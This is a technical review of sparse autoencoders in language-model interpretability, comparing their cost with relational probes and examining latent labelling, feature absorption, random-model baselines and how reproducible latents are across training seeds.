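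Gemma Scope also stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of hidden states and other activations. With 32-bit numbers, 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes for one position in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model again once. Reading the data was a bottleneck because training one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model requires over a gibibyte per second. They solved this by having SAEs for the same layer share one stream of data.

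Storing hidden states is worthwhile only if several SAEs use the same ones. Lieberum and his co-authors note that someone who already knows the exact settings may do better to produce the hidden states during training and discard them. This is usually the case in a checkpoint study after the first checkpoint.

Training each SAE was a small part of the project. An SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight Google TPUv3 chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens.

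In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger suite for Gemma 3, covering models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company reported that the suite took about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first, and that the trained networks had over a trillion parameters in total (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at two widths for every layer and up to four widths for four selected layers. Anyone studying a finished Gemma model can download these SAEs for free, but they can't replace SAEs trained on OLMo's intermediate checkpoints.

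### One SAE against 25 LREs

None of these projects compared the cost of an SAE with that of a relational probe. The rough estimate below makes that comparison and does not come from a published study. It assumes a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on 1 billion tokens from the middle layer.

Running a network takes about two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to change the weights takes about four more. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder with $4{,}096 \times 131{,}072$ weights each, or about 1.07 billion in total. The language model has to run only as far as its middle layer, so it uses only 3.5 billion of its weights.

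Most of the compute for an LRE goes into the Jacobian. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output number, so an output of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 passes. The estimate assumes 25 relations, with eight examples each and prompts of about 60 tokens. Each pass covers the half of the model between the middle layer and the output, and takes two operations per weight per token because the model's weights aren't being trained.

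| Task | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model to the middle layer | 2 × 3.5 billion × 1 billion | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Train the SAE | 6 × 1.07 billion × 1 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| **SAE in total** | | **1.3 × 10¹⁹** |
| **25 LREs at the middle layer** | 25 × 8 × 4,096 × (2 × 3.5 billion × 60) | **3.4 × 10¹⁷** |
| 25 LREs at each of 32 layers | 32 × the line above | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

At one layer, the SAE takes about 40 times as much compute to train as the 25 LREs. That comparison is per checkpoint, so with eight checkpoints both methods take eight times as much compute and the ratio stays the same.

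The ratio depends much more on how many layers the LREs cover. If a researcher fits the LREs separately at all 32 layers, they take almost as much compute as the single-layer SAE. Early layers take more compute than the middle one and late layers take less, but these differences even out. Scoring 10,000 test edits at each of ten ranks and 32 layers would add about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, because each edit takes one run of the model.

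SAEs take far more compute to train than LREs when both methods cover all 32 layers. Training one SAE per layer on the same texts would take about $2.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Fitting all 32 sets of LREs can take about $7 \times 10^{17}$, because a backward pass to the first layer goes through all the others and a program can save the gradients at each one. Even if the program ran a separate backward pass for each layer, the SAEs would take 20 times as many operations as the LREs.

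The number of concepts matters just as much. One LRE at one layer takes about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations and covers one relation. The SAE takes a fixed amount of compute however many concepts the researcher studies, about $10^{14}$ operations for each of its 131,072 latents. The two methods take equal compute at roughly 1,000 relations if the layer is known in advance, or at about 30 if the researcher fits the LREs separately at every layer.

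This comparison makes the SAE look better than it is, because some latents will be dead or duplicates and someone has to work out what the others mean. A latent also isn't equivalent to a relation. Still, researchers who expect to study many different questions about the same checkpoint can reuse an SAE with little extra compute, whereas they need a new LRE for every new relation.

By the same arithmetic, each of Chanin's 12-hour runs on Gemma-2-2B took about $4.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. At that speed, the SAE for the 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly 37 hours on one H100, and the 25 LREs at the middle layer would take roughly one hour. The GPU may process short prompts less efficiently, so the LREs could take several times longer.

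### Cheaper ways to train

The simplest way to reduce computation is to run the language model once for several SAEs. In the estimate above, running the model takes more than half of the operations needed to train an SAE. Training three SAEs with different sparsity levels would take $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations with a separate model run for each, but $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ with a shared run.

A single SAE can also serve several sparsity levels. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, changed the loss of a TopK SAE so that the reconstruction has to be good with any number of active latents up to a maximum $K$:

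$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from only the $j$ most active latents. An ordinary TopK SAE is trained on only the last of these terms, so it reconstructs poorly when a researcher keeps fewer latents than were used in training.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 1 billion tokens, one such SAE matched or beat separate SAEs trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. The added terms need little extra compute because the program can sum the latents' contributions one at a time and record the error as it goes. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an ordinary TopK SAE with similarly optimised code. Using one such SAE for three sparsity levels would reduce the estimated training compute from $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations to about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$.

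The method's automatic interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas SAEs trained separately tended to be less interpretable at 128. Balagansky and colleagues tested only one language model and did not ask people to judge the latents.

Training one SAE for each group of, say, four neighbouring layers would reduce compute further. This should work to some extent because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. With eight groups of four, training SAEs for all 32 layers would take about $6.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations instead of $2.2 \times 10^{20}$. This assumes that each SAE is trained on 1 billion hidden states in total. Training it on 1 billion from every layer in its group would remove most of the saving.

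McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. When they combined latents from SAEs on different layers, they got redundant ones that represented roughly the same concept. But they list whether latents match from one layer to the next as an open problem. A grouped SAE could also hide the changes a researcher is looking for. In GPT-J, for example, a single dictionary for layers 16 to 19 might obscure whatever makes the athlete-to-sport LRE fail after layer 17.

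Training a crosscoder on several layers is a different method from grouping, and it takes more compute than training ordinary SAEs. A crosscoder latent has a decoder direction for each layer it helps to reconstruct, so the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and his co-authors reduced this to roughly linear growth by using code that skips inactive latents.

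They also saved training time by copying latents from single-layer SAEs into the crosscoder. They started with the earliest layer and skipped the most similar latents in later layers to avoid duplicating concepts. They then lowered the number of active latents over 50,000 steps. At the end of training, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to the copied ones, so most of the early learning didn't need repeating. Starting from one layer's dictionary could presumably help the next layer's SAE train faster too. An SAE from an earlier checkpoint could be reused in the same way, but this would complicate the comparison between checkpoints.

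Another option is not to train a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in a layer's feed-forward network and treated them as latents. They compared these neurons with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the feed-forward network's output from its input. On the 113 classification tasks that Chanin found most reliable, the neurons did at least as well as the transcoders on all eight models.

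Neurons did much worse than transcoders on specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoders and almost never for neurons. Names of countries and capitals are similarly specific, so neurons are probably a poor choice for this task, although they require no extra training.

### When cost decides the matter

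Cost alone would not have ruled out SAEs for the OLMo study if one layer had been enough. At 37 hours each, SAEs for eight checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 300 H100-hours, or less than 1,000 dollars at an assumed price of 3 dollars an hour. SAEs for the smaller model would cost less. Merullo and his co-authors were evidently willing to pay for a substantial computation, since they ran one to search the training data.

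Training SAEs takes far more compute if the researchers don't know which layer to study. One SAE for each of 32 layers would take about 600 H100-hours per checkpoint, or 4,800 for eight checkpoints, before any repeats with other settings. Many university groups could not justify that for 25 relations, when LREs for all layers would take a few hours per checkpoint with the efficient method. With 150 checkpoints, even SAEs for a single layer would take over 5,000 H100-hours.

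The compute needed to train SAEs therefore matters most when the list of relations is short and there are many layers or checkpoints, as there often are in work on pretraining. It matters little in a study of one finished model, where a suitable SAE may already be available to download. Even with enough compute, a researcher is left with up to 131,072 unlabelled latents per checkpoint.

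## Why is it hard to say what a latent means?

Open-ended exploration of an SAE requires a label for every latent, but someone who already has a concept in mind, such as capital cities, only needs to find the latents for it. Merullo and his co-authors would only have needed to find particular latents in their OLMo study, since they chose their 25 relations in advance. Their concern that interpretable latents are not always easy to find applies to both tasks, because a description can fit dozens of examples of a latent's activity and still be wrong.

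### Automatic interpretation

Nobody can inspect 131,072 latents by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels and then test how well each label predicts the latent's activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this, which several later studies adopted. It works as follows:

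1. The language model and its SAE process 10 million tokens of web text, and the pipeline records where each latent is active.
2. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 short passages in which the latent is active. The active tokens are marked and their activations listed. The model writes a short description of what the passages have in common.
3. A scoring model receives the description and a new mix of passages, and decides which of them activate the latent. The share it gets right is the detection score. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the active ones.

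The main tests used 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 random ones that did not, so guessing gives about 0.5.

For example, one latent was active on "buffer" and similar words. When the labelling model was given examples from the whole range of activations, its label covered words for separation in space or time (buffers, zones, cushions) as well as "buff" and "Buffy", as in the television show. This label had a detection score of 0.93. When the model was given only the strongest activations, it produced a neater label about things that separate or protect, in settings from chemistry to computing. That label scored 0.74, presumably because it leaves out Buffy. The latent may mostly be responding to the letters "buff", but neither label describes a spelling pattern.

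Most labels score lower than 0.93. The median detection score for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B was about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also reports a median of 0.75, using the same method.

A label that scores 0.75 can still be wrong about most of the ordinary passages it flags, because half of the test passages activate the latent, whereas most latents are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Suppose a label correctly flags 55% of the active passages and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones, which gives a score of 0.75. In a million ordinary passages, of which 1,000 activate the latent, the label would flag 550 correctly and 49,950 incorrectly.

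Some latents don't get a label because the pipeline finds too few examples. In the Gemma SAE with 131,072 latents per layer, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Longer passages and text closer to the SAE's training data reduced these numbers. Latents for less frequently mentioned capitals, such as Ouagadougou, could easily be among those without labels.

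### What labels cost

Paulo and his co-authors put the cost of writing labels at 200 dollars per million latents. Scoring costs much more, because the scorer has to read many more passages. The table applies their 2024 prices to one dictionary of 131,072 latents:

| Step | Per latent | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Write a label (Llama 3.1 70B) | $0.0002 | $26 |
| Detection score (Llama) | $0.006 | $770 |
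| Fuzzing score (Llama) | $0.007 | $890 |
| Detection score (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $0.055 | $7,200 |

In simulation, an older scoring method, the scorer predicts the activation at every token. This costs at least five times as much as detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

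Labelling and scoring the dictionaries for one layer at eight checkpoints would cost about 6,400 dollars at these prices, several times the earlier estimate of less than 1,000 dollars for training the SAEs. But a researcher could label every latent in all eight dictionaries for about 210 dollars, and computing detection scores for only 1,000 latents in each would add less than 50 dollars. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid labelling, and the accuracy of the labels is a bigger concern.

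### Labels that fit the examples and are still wrong

Using examples from the whole range of activations helped with "buffer", but it can also make a label worse. For a latent about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a label with a detection score of 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54. Weak activations are often less clearly related to what the latent mainly responds to, so including them can hide the pattern.

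A label can also miss one of a latent's several meanings. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but whose label mentions only Socrates. If all the test passages were random, probably none would mention either, and the label would get a perfect score by predicting no activity. Paulo and his co-authors avoid this by including 100 active passages among the 200 they test, but a rare second meaning still has little effect on their score. If Los Angeles accounts for a tenth of the latent's activity, the incomplete label misses 10 of the 200 passages and can still score 0.95.

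Few of the random inactive passages mention any city, so for a latent that represents capital cities, the label "names of cities" would score almost as well as "capital cities". A better test would include near misses such as Sydney and Istanbul. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis. They count correct predictions on unseen examples as moderate evidence, but want tests with near misses and similar latents before calling the evidence stronger.

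Some latents clearly affect what the model writes next, even though the text that activates them has no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. A latent that promotes the names of capital cities could look just as meaningless to someone who reads only the passages that activate it.

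### Splitting and absorption

Better examples or tests could improve the labels considered so far. A more basic difficulty is that the dictionary may not have one latent for each concept.

One concept can be split over several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how the Gemma Scope SAEs represent the first letter of a word. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". A researcher who found only the first would underestimate how much information about the letter the SAE represents. But both latents are easy to label, and using them together solves the problem.

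Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent seems to represent a concept but does not activate on certain examples, because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a latent for "starts with L" that does not activate on "lion", because the latent for "lion" represents both the animal and the first letter.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $v$ the direction for "lion", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. If both features are present with strength 1, the hidden state for "lion" is $u + v$. The SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

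| | Active latents for "lion" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $u$ at 1, $v$ at 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorption | $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ at 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

Absorption lowers the loss whenever "lion" appears. It does not change the loss on words that start with L but have no latent of their own, because those words activate the general latent either way. Designs that limit the number of active latents also encourage absorption, since it uses one latent instead of two.

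In toy experiments, an SAE with four latents learned four artificial features perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE used a single latent with an activation of 1.42 for the pair, and the general feature's latent did not activate. If the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent was sometimes weakly active for the pair.

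In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE latent that anyone would label "short" but that also represented the word's first letter. The SAE had a more general latent for words starting with S, which was active on most such words but not on "short". The "short" latent's direction was only slightly aligned with that of a linear probe for the first letter (a cosine similarity of 0.12), but the latent was active about five times as strongly as the general one normally is. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

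They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Absorption is likely to affect countries and capitals too, because every capital is a city and every city is a place. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a latent for US cities that doesn't activate on New York. In a checkpoint study, a latent for capital cities might activate on Paris at first but not later, only because the second SAE has a latent for Paris that absorbed the concept. Detection scores probably wouldn't reveal this either, since the random inactive passages would rarely mention Paris.

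Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder removed absorption in the toy experiments, but reconstruction was worse when the features overlapped, and the post did not test it on a language model. There is more evidence for the Matryoshka design, which uses nested groups of latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) describe benchmark results in which this design substantially reduced both splitting and absorption. They add that its latents can still be redundant or combine several concepts, such as "red" and "triangle" in a single "red triangle" latent.

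### Good scores on models that have learned nothing

Even an accurate label may describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies used Pythia's own weights from before training, and others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They also ran a control that replaced each token in the text with a fresh random vector, so even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

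They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions scored similarly in every layer they tested, while the control scored near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

The likely reason is that random layers still pass on information about the input, which also lets linear probes score well on untrained models. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the token "Paris", and the label "the word Paris" is accurate and scores well. Heap et al. found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

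When Paulo and colleagues applied an SAE with random weights to a trained model, the SAE's detection score was only 0.54. A good average score is therefore evidence that an SAE found some regular structure, but not that the language model learned that structure.

In a study of checkpoints, the average score could therefore be high from the start and barely change while the model learns thousands of facts. A baseline from the untrained model would help too, as would checking whether latents from later checkpoints respond to more than single words. Heap and his co-authors tested only Pythia models, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

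### Which latents to evaluate, and how

Averages across latents can also mislead because they count every latent equally, although some contribute much more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang sorted each SAE's latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation, and sampled from each quarter. To score a label, they gave a language model three passages with low, medium and high activation and asked it to order them using only the label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six.

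Across more than 600 SAEs, labels for the most dominant quarter of latents gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, one of them JumpReLU. It was larger for TopK and BatchTopK, at 5 to 6 percentage points. I would therefore check the dominant latents separately rather than distrust them all.

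The dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7) as the average active latent.

Zhang and Wang call one form of this duplication "sharding". In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were almost never active together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the hidden state made the model more likely to produce the same word, "aim". Latents are usually labelled by when they are active, so the labels can hide what two latents have in common.

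Screening latents before labelling them could save effort. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They kept latents whose decoder directions had close matches in two other SAEs trained with different seeds. They then showed a language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated the latent, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't. This test requires no label, so a badly written description can't make a coherent latent fail.

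Of 141 latents, 17 were interpretable. The screen also kept 17 latents, but only nine of those were interpretable, so it discarded the other eight interpretable ones. Screening lowered the number of evaluations per interpretable latent from 8.3 to 1.9, a 4.4-fold reduction. This doesn't count the training of the two extra SAEs, which the authors think would probably outweigh the saving for a sample this small.

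The language model's judgements depended mostly on whether the highlighted positions had the same amino acid, rather than on biological function. A rule that used only the amino acids was slightly more accurate than the language model (36.3% against 34.3%) and passed 16 of the same 17 latents. Screening for latents that mostly respond to one amino acid found 14 of the 17 with 25 evaluations and needed only one SAE.

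The stability screen rejected some of the most informative latents, including four for zinc-binding sites and one for a specific three-part motif. That motif was 114 times as common where the latent was active as among other occurrences of the same amino acid. These numbers come from one layer of one model, and the group of latents was chosen after an earlier sample had shown no benefit. Still, the result resembles the one from random Pythia models. Automatic tests favour latents that respond to a single word or amino acid, because those are the easiest to recognise.

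### Finding the latent for a known concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can skip most of this labelling. They can write passages about capitals and similar passages about other cities, then look for latents that are active only on the first set. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, an agent had to choose one of 131,072 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. It could write as many test passages as it liked and see which latents they activated.

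The benchmark compares each choice with a latent that experts selected, using three scores:

| | Best agent on this score | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among all latents on texts about the concept | 75.35 | 100 |
| Separating those texts from near misses and unrelated texts | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.47 | 57.75 |

Kimi K3 had the best overall average among the agents, 65.82, compared with 85.56 for the experts. Agents were good at finding a latent that detected the concept, but adding its direction to the hidden state often had little effect on what the model wrote. The agents also frequently misread their own measurements. Some of the experts' latents came from a public collection of steering examples, which may explain part of the gap in steering.

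These results suggest that the search is feasible when a suitable latent exists. But every task in the benchmark had a known answer, while a researcher looking for capitals may find that the concept is split, absorbed or missing in the dictionary. A researcher who has labelled examples can also ask whether a single latent does as well as a supervised probe.

### A label chosen in advance can also be wrong

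A relational probe starts with its label, so there is no need to search for one. But a label such as "country to capital" describes the examples the researcher chose, and the fitted map may depend on something broader. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 79 relations, many with overlapping meanings. Maps fitted for one relation often worked for others, which suggests that they mainly extract a general property, such as a country or a gender, rather than a specific link between subject and object.

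Swaps between capitals and largest cities by Rohweder and colleagues supported the same conclusion. The researchers also replaced the part of the LRE that depends on the subject with the general associations from their "is known for" prompt. The altered LRE gave the correct sport for 21 of 24 athletes, and the original did so for 22. For capitals, the altered LRE was correct for 7 of 22 countries and the original for 12. The part that depends on the subject thus seems barely specific to the relation for sports, and somewhat more specific for capitals.

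A misleading probe label is easier to test than a misleading latent label, because the researcher can usually list the likely alternatives. For example, a map meant to find capitals might instead find each country's best-known city. The researcher can check this by scoring the map on countries where the two differ, such as Australia and Turkey. For a latent, the researcher first has to think of the right alternative, and the "buffer" example shows how unexpected it can be.

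## Does training the same autoencoder again give the same latents?

Training the same autoencoder again reproduces only some of the latents. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn dictionaries in which more than half of the latents have no close counterpart in the other run. A researcher needs to know the size of this effect before comparing checkpoints. If the SAEs for an early and a late checkpoint share only 40% of their latents, but two SAEs trained on the late checkpoint with different seeds also share only 40%, the mismatch between checkpoints is no evidence that the model changed.

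LREs avoid this problem because they have no random starting weights: the same eight examples at the same checkpoint always give the same matrix.

### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so latent 512 in one run might correspond to latent 9,034 in another, or to nothing at all. Matching is the search for these counterparts. Most studies compare decoder directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

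$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. The usual threshold for calling two latents the same is 0.7, which is far above chance but allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them.

In this made-up example, run A has three latents with labels, and the table gives their similarity to the three latents of run B:

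| Run A | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cities in general | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Percent signs | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

One rule matches every latent in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B, even if that neighbour is already matched to another latent. All three latents then have a match above 0.7, and the average similarity is 0.88. A stricter rule allows each latent only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, which here pairs the latents in the order of the table. "Cities in general" is paired with B2, at a similarity of 0.30, so only two of the three latents have a match above 0.7 and the average falls to 0.73.

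The same two dictionaries can therefore look 100% or 67% alike. For this or a similar reason, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three scores together: the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour is above 0.7, and a stricter share that also takes the encoder into account.

The two rules usually give similar results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm is much slower, though, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to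 match dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Dictionaries of 131,072 would take about eight times as long.

Latents with similar directions usually have similar meanings. Song and his co-authors had a language model label the latents in matched pairs and rate how alike the two labels were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 pairs.

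Two matched latents with high similarity may still have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have high similarity and how many pass an output test, which compares the effects of removing each latent. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

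### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. They matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

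The similarities formed two groups, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. Most latents were well above or well below the threshold, so it is less arbitrary than it looks.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents surprisingly little. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, so some latents might remain unique however many SAEs one trained.

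Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. The authors picked this example because the two scores differed so much, and latents that recurred in more runs had better label scores on average. Still, someone who had trained only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no such feature.

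Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they counted the number $X_i$ of other SAEs that had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7, and estimated the probability that it reappears:

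$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

In the paper, a latent is stable if this value is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Another table in the paper has 45% and 8% for the same layer and width, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Longer training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off. It was about 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the researchers normally used. The stable share was still rising at that point, but more and more slowly.

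### Why the published figures differ

Song and his co-authors report a more encouraging result, an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. At first sight, this seems inconsistent with the 42% figure for the same language model.

| SAEs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer, 131,072 latents | Share with a counterpart in another run (encoder and decoder) | 30% |
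| Pythia-160M, feed-forward layer, 32,768 latents | The same | 42% |
| GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents | Share with a counterpart in at least 95% of other runs (decoder only) | 52% |
| The same GPT-2 SAEs | Average share with a counterpart in another run (decoder only) | 75% |
| Pythia-160M, residual stream, 16,384 latents | Average similarity of one-to-one pairs (decoder only) | 0.80 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The 52% for GPT-2 is the share of latents that recur in almost every run. The figure to compare with 42% is the 75%, which is the average of $\hat{p}_i$ and so the expected share of latents found in one other run. Song's 0.80 is an average similarity, not a share of latents, although 83% of his pairs had a similarity above 0.58. His team also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is close to a best case.

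Width probably explains some of the rest. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs and in those with more active latents per token. But greater width doesn't always reduce stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

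Nobody has varied model size while holding everything else fixed, so the low figure for Llama 3 8B does not show that larger language models have less reproducible SAEs. Gemma-2-2B is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, yet only 1% to 2% of latents at its layer 12 were unstable. A researcher who wants a baseline for OLMo-7B would have to measure it on that model.

Results conflict on how the sparsity rule affects overlap between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, and so did Gerasimov and his co-authors, whose ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents. Song's team found the reverse on Pythia-160M. Their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs matched most closely, while their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. Duplicate latents may be one factor. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found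 many near-identical latents in ReLU SAEs, and a nearest-neighbour rule can count each copy as a separate match. Duplication can't fully explain the conflict, because Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching.

### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and his co-authors switched latents off to test whether the unstable ones did anything. If they did nothing, a researcher could discard them and compare the rest. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the model ran on the reconstructed hidden states.

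Stable and unstable latents also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to "Tor" at the start of words. One stable latent responded to the names of languages, such as English, Spanish and Arabic. Given only the label, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

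This is fairly good news for a study of countries and capitals, whose latents should be closer to "names of languages" than to "words starting with Tor". Rare names are a different matter. Song and his co-authors sorted matched pairs from two TopK SAEs by how often the latents were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
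| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Retraining the autoencoder with a different seed might well reproduce a latent for Paris but not one for Ouagadougou. Few texts mention Ouagadougou, so the missing latent would barely change the average loss.

Gerasimov's team also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many labels still had high detection scores, as Heap and his co-authors had found on Pythia, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a convincing label that a latent reflects something the model learned, though this was tested on only one model.

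### Changing the size of the dictionary

The SAEs in each comparison so far have had the same number of latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 to find out whether a larger dictionary only splits a smaller one's features more finely or also contains new ones.

Their method, stitching, copies a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents without a counterpart above 0.7 similarity tended to improve the reconstruction, and the others tended to make it worse.

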